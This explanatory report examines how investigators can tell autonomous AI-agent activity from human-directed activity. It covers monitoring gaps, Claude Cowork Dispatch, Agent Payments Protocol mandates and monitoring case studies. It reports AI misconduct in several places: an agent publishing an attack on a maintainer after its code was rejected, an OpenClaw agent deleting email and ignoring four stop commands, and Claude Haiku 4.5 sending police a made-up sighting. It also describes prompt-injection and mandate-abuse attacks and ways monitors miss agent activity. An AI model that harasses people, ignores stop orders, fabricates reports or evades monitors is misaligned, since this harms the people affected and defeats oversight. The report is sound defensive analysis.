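In the time zone Shambaugh used, the attack appeared in the night or early morning of Wednesday. This timing doesn't show whether the operator was away either, since they may have been awake or in another time zone.

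Shambaugh later gave his own odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | How well 59 hours of activity fit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | Well |
| The operator ordered the attack or approved it | 20% | Well |
| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand, and posed as an agent | 5% | Badly |

The timestamps make the last explanation less likely. They do little to distinguish the other two, because an agent with timed jobs would work through the night whether or not its operator had stepped in once. Shambaugh's preference for the first therefore has to rest on other evidence, including the agent's apology and the lack of further attacks, which he thought a troll would be unlikely to arrange. He also pointed out that the attack stayed online after the apology, as if nobody was managing the blog.

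### Why the time-of-day plot was misleading

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by hour of the day, but he did not trust the result. Much of the activity was replies to other people, so he thought the plot mostly reflected when GitHub users in the United States were awake.

Event-triggered tasks in Claude Code and ChatGPT have the same problem. Suppose an agent's sponsoring user lives in Berlin and the agent answers programmers in New York, who mostly write between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. The agent will be busiest from 3 to 11 p.m. Berlin time. An analyst might take it for a person with an office job in New York, and a temporal baseline would record the New Yorkers' working hours as the agent's own. If the New Yorkers went on holiday, the agent's behavior would seem to have changed.

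The delay before each reply is more informative than the time of day it is posted. In this invented example, the agent checks for comments on the hour and at half past, and the person sleeps from midnight to 7 a.m.

| Comment arrives (Berlin time) | Agent replies | Person replies |
|---|---|---|
| 4:10 p.m. | 4:30 p.m. (20 minutes) | 4:45 p.m. (35 minutes) |
| 9:40 p.m. | 10:00 p.m. (20 minutes) | 9:55 p.m. (15 minutes) |
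| 2:05 a.m. | 2:30 a.m. (25 minutes) | 7:20 a.m. (5 hours 15 minutes) |

An analyst can learn almost nothing from the first two comments. The third distinguishes the two cases, so even a few night-time comments can be more informative than hundreds in the afternoon. A baseline for this kind of agent should record its usual response time and how often it acts without a trigger.

Such a baseline would probably not have flagged the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent blogged often and the post had an obvious trigger, the closed request. The post was unusual because it attacked a named person, which a team could notice only by looking at its content.

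#### A study that leaves replies out

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) dealt with the problem by ignoring replies. Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, most of them running on OpenClaw, that opened in late January 2026. To find out which agents were posting on a schedule and which were being prompted by people, Li took the gaps between each agent's new posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean. This ratio, called the coefficient of variation, is 0 when the gaps are perfectly even and about 1 when posts come at random times.

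Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous (below 0.5) and 54.8% as influenced by humans (above 1).

The cutoffs are hard to defend, because a scheduled agent doesn't have to post every time it wakes. If it wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before, the coefficient of variation is

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71, and one that posts at a quarter of them scores 0.87. Li's method would classify an agent running without any human involvement as autonomous only if it posted at more than three quarters of its wake-ups. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), a review of research on these platforms, reports a related finding by Eziz that Moltbook's four-hour heartbeat did not show up reliably in post times.

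Li acknowledged that the study had no confirmed examples of human-operated or scheduled agents to test against, and that an operator could imitate a heartbeat by prompting an agent at regular intervals. The main check was a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which every agent needed new credentials. The results are hard to interpret because Li writes in one place that agents with human operators came back first and in another that scheduled agents did.

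Shambaugh cited this study as estimating that humans posing as bots produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, and counted it as evidence that a person might have posed as MJ Rathbun. But Li's figure is a share of agents, not of activity, and an irregular schedule is weak evidence that a human is operating an account.

### The operator's account

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack, then contacted Shambaugh anonymously. They described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach.

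The operator had told the agent to create timed jobs for almost everything and to manage them itself. The jobs included checking for mentions on GitHub, finding projects, proposing code and answering comments. An agent with such jobs would be active at regular intervals day and night, which fits the timestamps well.

The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies" with minimal supervision. When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to respond without asking. After it reported the angry reaction to the attack, they told it only to "act more professional". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One sentence in the statement reads "I did tell it what to say", but the denials around it suggest the word "not" is missing.

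If this is true, the agent was unattended for most of the time but its operator was always reachable. These exchanges don't appear in the GitHub record, so a check for continuous activity would have given the same result whether the operator ignored the agent or read its reports every evening.

The six days matter for the same reason. This operator knew about the complaints and kept the agent running, unlike a user who fails to stop an agent because they are asleep. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and it then became inactive on GitHub. An alert to the sponsoring user is useful only if that person is willing to act on it.

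The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. This would weaken a check for continuous activity at any one provider. If the operator rotated among three providers every eight hours, each would see a 16-hour gap every day, long enough for a night's sleep and an evening off. GitHub had the most complete outside record because all the work ended up there.

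### Can anyone establish autonomy without the prompts?

Some readers questioned Shambaugh's claim that the agent was autonomous. In a comment on Schneier's security blog post *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can know whether it was without seeing the prompt. A reader of Shambaugh's blog found the attack too different in tone from the agent's other posts, and suspected that the operator had been playing a character and had taken the rejection personally.

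The operator did publish the SOUL.md file. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down, but it also included one not to be an asshole, and none to attack anyone. The file makes an unprompted attack more plausible, but it does not answer Feenberg, because nobody outside can verify it and the operator did not release the messages they sent during the 59 hours. The file's authorship is also uncertain, because OpenClaw agents can edit their own SOUL.md and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared.

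Shambaugh thought it mattered less than people assumed whether the operator ordered the attack or the agent started it alone, since harassment that is easy to order is just as worrying. The difference matters considerably for detection. Requiring the operator's approval before each post might have stopped an agent acting alone, but it would not stop an operator who wanted the attack.

The operator's computer probably held better evidence. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw saves a separate history of timed jobs and a transcript of each session, with the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and whatever reasoning the model provider reveals. An investigator could find the command that published the attack and read backwards to see whether a timed job or a message from the operator had started the run. Gruber and Hilgert propose sorting actions into four groups: directly instructed, derived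 from an ambiguous instruction, initiated by the agent, and indeterminate. On the public evidence alone, the attack is indeterminate.

These records have weaknesses too. When an agent hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper's transcript labels the request as coming from a user, although no person wrote it. The operator could also alter a transcript before sharing it. To detect this, investigators can look for tool calls that appear in OpenClaw's running logs but not in the transcript. However, OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts up, so it had probably deleted the logs from the night of the attack by the time the operator came forward.

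### An experiment on agents without a task

If nobody ordered the attack, the agent's behaviour came from its model, its instructions and its surroundings. In an earlier paper, *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tried to isolate the model's part by removing the task. The experiment used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, each run three times. Szeider told each agent in its prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each run had ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its input for the next.

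The agents could store and search their own notes and send messages to a human operator, who answered but did not start conversations. They had no access to the web, files or other people.

Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked on it over many cycles. One agent designed a search algorithm based on ant colonies, wrote code for it and looked for errors in the code. In four runs, the agent tested ideas about its own behaviour, such as whether it could predict its next action. In the other seven, it wrote philosophically about its own nature. The pattern depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophical writing.

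In the 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This is weak reassurance about an agent like MJ Rathbun. Even if the runs were independent, seeing no cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, at 95% confidence. The agents also had little opportunity to cause harm, and their prompt encouraged them to explore. MJ Rathbun had a goal, a public blog, access to strangers' projects and an instruction not to back down, and someone rejected its work.

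The agents with the seven self-assigned projects worked on them steadily for many cycles, though their only instruction was to do as they liked. Steady work on one project therefore does not by itself show investigators that an agent is following a person's instructions.

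## Claude Cowork controlled from a phone while the computer is unattended

MJ Rathbun's operator directed the agent with short messages that left no trace on GitHub. An employee can similarly direct an agent on an office computer by typing on a phone that the employer does not monitor. The employee may be following every step remotely even though nobody is touching the computer's keyboard or mouse.

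Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work such as reports and spreadsheets. In March 2026 Anthropic added Dispatch, which lets a user message Claude from a phone and have it work on their desktop computer. About a week later Anthropic let Claude operate the computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic's announcement, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), gives the example of a morning briefing that Claude prepares while the user is on the train.

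### How Dispatch works

Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* and the product's documentation describe a sequence like this:

1. The user leaves the computer awake and online with the Claude desktop app open. The app registers the computer as a Dispatch host.
2. The user types a task on the phone. The phone and the computer show the same continuous conversation.
3. The Dispatch agent divides the work into tasks and runs each as a separate session, in Cowork for office work or in Claude Code for programming.
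4. If a task needs permission for an action, Dispatch forwards the request to the user. After ten minutes without an answer, it denies the request and the task continues without that action.
5. Claude posts the result in the conversation, and the phone shows a notification.

Claude tries the most precise tool first, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. It starts with connectors, which are direct links to services such as Gmail or Slack, then tries a browser, and clicks and types on the screen only if neither works. In the browser, it can use websites where the user is already signed in. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* warns that this traffic looks to a website like ordinary traffic from the user's computer, even when the user is controlling Claude from a phone.

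Dispatch is now in limited beta, and Anthropic no longer offers it to new users. Since 6 October 2026, new Cowork tasks on Anthropic's individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) have run on the company's servers, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*. A user can still start such a task at a desk and steer it from a phone, and Claude can reach the computer's browser and connected folders while the desktop app is open. GitHub has a similar feature for Copilot, its programming assistant, and *Limit remote control to managed devices* (2026) describes a setting that restricts which computers can host remotely controlled sessions.

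### The DTEX simulations

DTEX, a security firm that sells software for monitoring employees' computers, ran simulations to test what such software could detect when someone controlled Cowork from a phone. DTEX's *Detecting Claude Cowork Insider Threat Activity*, from around May 2026, describes two of the simulations in detail. In both, the testers gave every instruction through Dispatch on a phone.

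In the first simulation, Claude used a browser plugin to open Salesforce, where companies keep customer and sales records. It had Salesforce's AI assistant summarise the sales that the company was at risk of losing, then opened Outlook and pasted the summary into a new draft email. Claude worked in the user's existing Salesforce session, so it never had to sign in. The simulation took 24 minutes, the longest of those DTEX ran.

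In the second, Claude packed selected files into an archive and sent it to Anthropic's servers through the Cowork app. This took 10 minutes, the shortest time, probably because Claude did not use the browser plugin.

DTEX concluded that a phone-controlled agent could find data, gather it, send it out and cover its tracks in under half an hour. The two simulations support only part of this. The first ended with an unsent draft, and the second sent the files to the agent's own provider, although Dispatch users can open finished files on their phones. DTEX does not describe Claude covering its tracks in either simulation.

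The short task times are still a problem for a rule based on how long the user has been away. The example rule for delegated access gave no points for a gap under 30 minutes. If a thief started either task one minute after an employee went to lunch, Claude would finish before the gap reached 30 minutes, and the rule would raise no alert.

### What a monitor on the computer can see

The monitor recorded which program started which. The Claude app started its helper programs in a consistent pattern, which helped distinguish the agent's activity from the user's even though both ran under the same account. The monitor also recorded traffic to Anthropic, including messages that described the buttons and fields Claude was looking for on a web page. These messages revealed Claude's immediate goals almost word for word.

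It could not capture what the tester had typed on the phone. DTEX calls this an "attribution gap" in the description of a workshop on the tests, but maintains that behaviour on the computer is still the strongest signal. That seems right for showing that an agent acted and what it did, but it is much less convincing as evidence of who asked, because the same instruction from a different person would produce the same behaviour.

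The monitor also had two smaller gaps. It did not directly show which files Claude had read for the archive, and it credited a core part of Windows, instead of Cowork, with creating the archive.

A monitor will probably detect less of the agent's activity in newer sessions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, security software on the computer cannot observe the agent's main work when Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers. Requests for local files or the browser still pass through the desktop app, but a task that uses only connectors may leave no activity on the computer.

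### Missing keyboard and mouse input

DTEX's list of signals for agents includes "machine-only activity", meaning activity on a computer without the usual signs of a person. DTEX's earlier advisory, *Detecting Agentic AI on Endpoints Before Data Exfiltration*, includes the same signal, along with bursts of file activity that no person appears to have triggered.

A monitor can measure idle time, the gap between the last keyboard or mouse input and the agent's action. On Windows, a program can get the time of the last input by calling GetLastInputInfo, which Microsoft's *GetLastInputInfo function (winuser.h)* describes as useful for detecting idleness.

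That function covers only the Windows session in which the program calling it is running. Microsoft (2026) describes developers who tried to check users' sessions by calling it from a background service, which runs in its own session. The function always reported no input since the computer had started. A monitor with this fault would treat every employee as absent all day.

The monitor also has to ignore clicks and keystrokes that software generates, or an agent that operates the screen will make its user seem to be at the desk.

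Real human input does not show that the person is responsible for everything happening on the computer either. Android Authority's *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously* (2026) reports that the two can work at once. On recent versions of macOS, Claude can work in background windows without taking over the pointer or keyboard, and it generally waits if the user is typing. An employee could be writing a letter while a hijacked agent copies customer records in another window, and the idle time would be close to zero.

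### Three explanations for the same activity

Suppose the employee leaves the desk at 12:31 p.m. and Claude starts copying a Salesforce summary into an Outlook draft at 1:10 p.m. The employee may have asked for this from a café, or a scheduled task may have started. Someone else may also be giving the instructions, using the employee's phone or signing in to the employee's Claude account on another device. In every case, the monitor on the computer would record an agent working with no human input.

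Records from outside the computer can separate most of these explanations:

| | New message just before 1:10 p.m. | Run in the scheduled-task history | Sign-in from an unfamiliar device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee using their phone | Yes | No | No |
| Scheduled task | No | Yes | No |
| Someone else using the employee's phone | Yes | No | No |
| Someone else using the account on their own device | Yes | No | Yes |

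#### Messages and scheduled runs

For the first column, an organisation needs records from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes transcripts that contain each session's prompts and the agent's actions, with times and a verified user ID. The transcripts are in beta for Enterprise customers and would show what the person typed on the phone.

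Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how Team and Enterprise customers can also export a live stream of events. An ID links each action to the prompt that led to it, and the events show whether a user approved an action or Claude took it under existing permissions. For sessions that start on a phone, the export leaves out the text of the prompt, but the time of the prompt may be enough to tell a new request from a scheduled run.

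Neither record is likely to help if an employee uses Dispatch on a personal account, because Dispatch requires an individual plan and the company records are available only on business plans. The employer would have to ask to see the employee's conversation.

A team can fill in the second column from the list Anthropic gives users of each scheduled task's upcoming and past runs. It should compare each run's start time with the schedule, because a user can also run a saved task on demand. It should also check who created the task and when. Dispatch lets users set up scheduled tasks by message, so someone who stole the phone for five minutes could create a task that keeps running every day after the owner has the phone back.

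#### The employee or someone else

The transcript does not show whether the employee or an impostor was using the account, because the verified user ID belongs to the account and would be the same for both. A list of sign-ins can reveal an impostor on another device. Anthropic provides one in its government version of Claude, where users can see each active sign-in and end it remotely. Organisations can also require a trusted device and a recent sign-in for Cowork sessions on Anthropic's servers, which should stop many impostors from starting a session.

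These checks do not help if the impostor has the employee's own unlocked phone. The first and third rows of the table are identical, so a security team would have to contact the employee another way, such as through a desk phone or a colleague in the same room. A message to the mobile phone would reach the impostor, who could also approve any permission requests that Dispatch forwarded.

Those requests give some evidence about whether anyone is available. An approval within a minute suggests somebody has the phone in hand, while a request that expires after ten minutes suggests nobody was watching. An expired request is better evidence of an unattended run than an idle keyboard is.

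### Approved use and harmless alerts

If a company bans Cowork, the pattern in which Cowork's programs start is enough to justify an alert. DTEX warns that once a company approves this kind of use, the same consistent pattern raises the "noise floor", the level of harmless activity that the monitor picks up.

The few unauthorised sessions become hard to find among the harmless ones controlled from a phone, as they do when employees give their agents nightly jobs. Alerting only on sessions without human input at the computer would exclude few of the harmless ones, because people mostly use a phone when they are away from the computer.

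DTEX recommends comparing the activity with the company's policy. In its example, a company allows only engineers to use Cowork, and not with cloud services, so an agent that opens Salesforce stands out whether or not anyone is at the desk. This works less well for a sales team allowed to use Claude in Salesforce. Monitoring that team would require checking what the agent does with the data, such as addressing an email to someone outside the company.

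### Summer Yue's inbox

Having a phone does not guarantee that a user can control an agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue described losing control of an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing* identifies her as director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described the screenshots.

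Yue had asked the agent to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses an earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting messages.

Yue noticed quickly and asked from her phone at 6:00 p.m. what was going on. At 6:01 she told the agent not to do it, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop in capital letters. It kept issuing commands, including one with a note to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. She later told the agent she could not stop it until she "killed all the processes on the host", in a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing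 a Bomb'*.

The evidence is Yue's own account and screenshots. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists a single news article about them. Compaction explains why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it ignored four messages. The agent may not have read the messages until it finished the commands it was already running.

A detector using the computer's input record would have classed Yue as absent, while one using a record of her phone messages would have classed her as present and directing the agent. Neither would have revealed that the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop. A monitor with access to the conversation could check for this and end the process itself.

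Cowork's software checks permissions before an action runs, and if Dispatch forwards a request to a phone and nobody answers, the request is denied. Yue's requirement for approval lacked this safeguard because it was in the conversation, where compaction could remove it. The safeguard covers only actions that need a new approval, so it would not stop a series of deletions that the user had already allowed.

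Anthropic warns Dispatch users that a mistaken or manipulated instruction could lead to actions that are hard to undo, and advises them to learn beforehand how to disconnect Claude quickly. The right method depends on where the agent runs. Yue could stop her agent by going to the computer. If a Cowork session runs on Anthropic's servers, closing the desktop app cuts off access to the local files and browser, but the session continues and can still use its connectors. If it were deleting email through a connector, the user would have to stop the session or revoke the connector's access.

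Before relying on a phone to stop the agent, users could give it a long, harmless job, such as renaming a thousand copies of a file, then try to stop it from the phone and measure how long it keeps going. An agent that deletes two emails a second would delete 360 more during a three-minute delay.

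## Purchases made while the buyer is absent under the Agent Payments Protocol

Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched in September 2025, a buyer signs a record of what an agent may purchase, and the businesses involved check the purchase against it before any money moves. The signed record is direct evidence of what the buyer wanted, while the time of day, sign-in records and keyboard inactivity are only indirect evidence. A purchase made at 3 a.m. therefore needs no explanation if it matches the record.

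### Current version and adoption

Version 0.1 of AP2 detailed only purchases made with the buyer present and left the rest for later. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which added "Human Not Present" payments. Google also donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, as it explained in *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. According to the alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments working group. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair another group, which works on how users delegate actions to agents.

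Adoption is recent. In August 2026, a security analysis of version 0.2 found no complete public deployment to test (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). In November, Google announced that purchases through its assistant Gemini would use the protocol. Users can set a hard spending cap beforehand, according to Newsroom America (*Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries*, 2026). Rijo lists the card payments as a feature for US users (*Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, 2026). Rao and AssembleDebug describe a page where users can review what Gemini has bought (*Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*, 2026).

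None of this shows that many people have agents buy things while they are away. In Google's example, Gemini asked about wattage and colour before buying a charger, so the buyer was still involved.

### The signed records

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and the merchant sells them. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the means of payment, and the merchant's payment processor handles the charge. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the buyer what they are about to approve. The screen must run on ordinary code rather than a language model, which could be tricked into showing the wrong thing.

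The signed records are called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning that it sets limits for a future purchase, or closed, meaning that it approves one particular purchase. (Version 0.1 used the names Cart Mandate and Intent Mandate, which still appear in older articles.)

| Record | Main contents | Signer | Who checks it |
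|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout Mandate | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | Buyer | Merchant |
| Open Payment Mandate | Limits on amount, payee, card and date | Buyer | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | The merchant's final order | Buyer if present, agent if absent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Exact amount, payee and card | Buyer if present, agent if absent | Credential provider, payment processor and sometimes the card network |

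The buyer can sign with their own key or, once the buyer approves, the agent's provider can sign for them with a key it holds. Both closed mandates contain a hash of the merchant's order, a short code that changes if the order changes, so a thief cannot attach an approved payment to a different order.

### Buying with the buyer present

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out this sequence:

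1. The buyer describes what they want, and the agent fills a cart.
2. The merchant signs the final order, including the price.
3. The agent chooses a card and drafts the two closed mandates.
4. The trusted surface shows them to the buyer, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The surface then signs them.
5. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
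6. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the cart and starts the payment. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

### Buying with the buyer absent

The buyer's approval now comes before the agent has found anything to buy:

1. The buyer describes what they want, and the agent drafts open mandates with limits.
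2. The trusted surface shows the limits, the buyer approves them, and the surface signs. The mandates name the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching secret key can use them.
3. The buyer leaves.
4. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, the merchant signs the final order.
5. The agent drafts the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
6. The credential provider receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It issues a token if the purchase is within the buyer's limits.
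7. The merchant makes the same comparison with the two Checkout Mandates, and the payment goes ahead as before.

The buyer's limits serve the same purpose as a registered task in a detection rule, but the checks happen before the action instead of after it. The buyer's absence is also on record, since a purchase the agent signed under an open mandate is by definition one the buyer did not approve individually.

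The card network may not learn that the buyer was absent. Version 0.1 of AP2 required the Payment Mandate to show the network and the card's issuer whether an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present. In the current documentation, the payment message "may" include signals that an agent was involved, and no listed field of the Payment Mandate records whether the buyer was present. A network that receives both Payment Mandates can determine this from the signatures, but the credential provider does not have to share the mandates. A bank without this information might decline a legitimate purchase because it was made at 3 a.m.

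### Two tickets at 3 a.m.

Suppose that on 1 June a buyer authorises an agent to buy two standing tickets for a concert for up to $400 in total, only from a seller called Northgate, and only until the end of 5 June. The tickets go on sale overnight, and the agent buys two for $380 at 3 a.m. on 3 June. The table shows what happens in this case and what would happen if one detail were different.

| Check | As planned | Price is $420 | Another seller | Bought on 7 June |
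|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer signed the limits and the named agent signed the purchase | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Two tickets of the right type | Pass | Pass | Pass if the item code is the same | Pass |
| Merchant is on the list | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Amount is $400 or less | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Payee is on the list | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Deadline has not passed | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
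| **Result** | Agent gets the tickets | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The credential provider checks the amount, the payee and the deadline before the merchant receives the token, so it should stop all three altered purchases.

The protocol does not check the time of day. The buyer can set the earliest and latest time for the payment, but these define one continuous period, so the standard limits cannot restrict purchases to the buyer's waking hours over five days. A developer could define a new kind of limit for this, but a business that did not recognise it would have to refuse the purchase.

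The seller's name appears in two lists, the merchant list and the payee list. The merchant itself checks the merchant list, so that list gives little protection against a dishonest merchant. The payee list matters more because the credential provider checks it. If the buyer's Payment Mandate lists no payees, the provider has no name to compare with the seller's.

The date limit applies to a payment date in the closed mandate, but that field is optional, and omitting it means immediate payment. The safest course is to give the open mandates an expiry time as well. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish. The sample mandates expire after an hour, which would be too short for tickets that go on sale in two days.

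### When the limits don't match the buyer's wishes

A buyer may care about things that the standard limits do not cover. In one of the protocol's examples, a user wants two tickets as close to the main stage as possible for at most $1,000. Version 0.2 has standard limits for items and merchants, but none for distance from the stage. The agent would have to turn this preference into a list of acceptable ticket codes, and those codes may not exist before the sale opens.

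The Agent Payments Protocol lets a merchant require the buyer to return. For example, if three kinds of ticket fit the request, the merchant can ask the buyer to choose. The merchant could instead sell the cheapest suitable tickets without asking. Asking protects the buyer's wishes but is less convenient, since the tickets may sell out while the buyer sleeps.

The limits can also be wrong from the start because the agent drafts them. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a buyer who wanted a camera for no more than $50:

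1. A software update had loosened the instructions of a helper agent that compared draft limits with the buyer's request.
2. The merchant's catalogue claimed that a $50 purchase might need authorisation for up to $80. Its price tool returned a range of $50 to $80 and no payee.
3. The shopping agent drafted a mandate with an $80 maximum and no limit on who could receive the money. The helper agent raised no objection.
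4. The trusted surface presented the $80 as headroom for a camera expected to cost $50, and the buyer approved it.
5. The merchant charged $80 for the same camera, and every signature was valid.

The attack requires several failures, and the buyer had a chance to notice the higher figure, but a person who sees many such screens will probably stop reading them closely. The researchers recommend that ordinary code compare the maximum with the buyer's stated limit and refuse to sign if the maximum is higher. The screen should also show clearly when the payment can go to any payee.

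Even an exact limit can be misapplied if programs use different units. The rules for the amount limit require whole cents, so $400 is written as 40000, but an example in the documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. A program that followed the rules might reject that figure or read it as about one dollar. A program that read cents as dollars would raise a $400 limit to $40,000.

### An agent misled within its limits

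AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text gives an agent new instructions, and they treat every agent as a potential attacker. They rely on the limits to cap the damage when an attacker hijacks an agent.

Narrower limits make this defence stronger. In the ticket example, a hijacked agent could overpay, but only for two standing tickets from Northgate. If the buyer had named no seller or ticket type, an attacker could direct the agent to a fake shop and take the full $400. A lower price limit reduces the possible loss but makes the agent more likely to miss the tickets over a few dollars.

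The agent might exceed the cap by using the same permission twice. The protocol forbids this unless the first attempt was rejected, but the shopping agent has to follow that rule, and it may be the attacker. Credential providers, networks and payment processors "may" reject overlapping purchases but do not have to. If none of them kept track of earlier purchases, the agent could buy two pairs of tickets for $760. The designers suggest having ordinary code check each purchase before the agent's key signs it, which would stop a misled language model but not someone who had stolen the key.

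Aviv and colleagues rated this kind of reuse as a medium risk, at 6.3 out of 10 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents acting at once. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high, including the false catalogue terms in the camera example (7.2). Eight other raters scored 25 of the threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings matched the original severity level, so the scores seem fairly consistent. The team demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-risk threats, but on a test system it had built, so the results don't show how often the attacks would succeed against Gemini or another product.

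#### Disputes

The mandates and receipts can later show what the buyer approved and what each business received. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that this is no help when an agent buys something its user did not approve, which is partly right. If the agent had paid $420, the signed limit would be strong evidence for the buyer. But if it paid $400 for tickets that Northgate was selling to everyone else for $250, the same record would probably favour the merchant, because the purchase was within the limits. The specification leaves disputes to others to handle, and each payment network sets its own rules on who bears the loss.

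### Stolen keys

A thief who steals the agent's secret key also needs a copy of an open mandate to buy anything, and can buy only within that mandate's limits and before it expires. A thief who can use the buyer's key can sign new mandates with any limits. Where the agent's provider signs for its users, the provider's key is the most valuable to a thief, who could use it to create mandates for any of those users. AP2 therefore requires providers to keep this key out of the agent's reach and to use it only through the trusted surface.

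Time of day is a useful signal for new open mandates because the buyer must be present to approve them, while an agent can make a purchase at any hour. If a buyer has never approved a mandate between midnight and 6 a.m., a new one at 3 a.m. is more suspicious than a 3 a.m. purchase under an old mandate. A wallet provider could keep a baseline of when each buyer signs mandates and ignore when their agents buy.

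A criminal with a stolen card number may be able to fake evidence that the cardholder was present, without stealing a key. Banks often respond to a risky payment with a challenge, such as a code sent to the cardholder's phone. Aviv and colleagues found that Google's sample code lets the shopping agent fill in the risk information that accompanies a payment, and that no business checks where it came from. A criminal running their own agent could therefore write that the cardholder had already passed a challenge. The researchers recommend accepting risk information only from an authorised source that has signed it.

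### Cancelling while the buyer sleeps

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) recommends that shopping agents notify users even when working alone, and let them manage their active mandates. If the buyer withdrew a mandate, an honest agent would stop. But the verification steps do not require the merchant or the credential provider to check for a withdrawal, so someone with copies of the mandate and the agent's key could keep using them until the mandate expired, unless the buyer also had the card blocked.

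A notification sent at 3:01 a.m. arrives after the purchase, and a sleeping buyer may not read it until 7. The expiry time is more dependable because it takes effect even while the buyer is asleep, which is a good reason to keep it short.

### OpenAI's watch mode

OpenAI took the opposite approach with watch mode, which it introduced in January 2025 for Operator, its web-browsing agent. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI kept watch mode in ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, in July 2025. That October it described a similar pause on financial sites for the agent in its Atlas browser.

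Watch mode requires the user to be present while the agent works, whereas AP2 lets the agent make purchases while the user is away. A user who is watching can notice problems that the preset limits don't cover, such as tickets for seats behind a pillar. But the software can only detect whether the user is active, not whether they are paying attention.

| | AP2 with the buyer absent | Watch mode |
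|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | The buyer must choose exact limits | The user only has to describe the task |
| During the purchase | The buyer is free unless someone requires them to return | The user must stay on the page |
| Tickets on sale at 3 a.m. | The agent can buy them | The agent pauses unless the user is awake |
| Hijacked agent | The limits cap the loss if the checks work | The user may notice and stop it |
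| Support needed | Merchants and payment firms must adopt the protocol | The agent can use ordinary websites |

The last row shows a large practical difference for now. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that just 26 sites had adopted the Universal Commerce Protocol, a companion standard that lets agents order from merchants.

The difference in effort is largest for repeated purchases. Suppose an agent places a weekly grocery order of up to $150 and takes ten minutes each time. If the shopping site required watch mode, the buyer would spend nearly nine hours a year watching. AP2 lets the buyer approve a year of weekly payments at once, which might take two minutes. But a hijacked agent could then spend up to $7,800 over the year if the buyer never looked at the receipts. If the buyer renewed the permission every four weeks, the approvals would take 26 minutes a year and no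 single permission would allow more than $600.

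## Anthropic's unattended agent runs and the false police tip of July 2026

OpenAI's watch mode only makes sense if an agent has a user who might leave. When an AI company tests its own models, software starts the agents in large batches and nobody can follow each run. Every run is unattended, so a missing user session doesn't distinguish a bad run from the others. In one such test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up sighting in a real murder case, and Anthropic did not notice for 72 days.

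### Why the tests ran unattended and online

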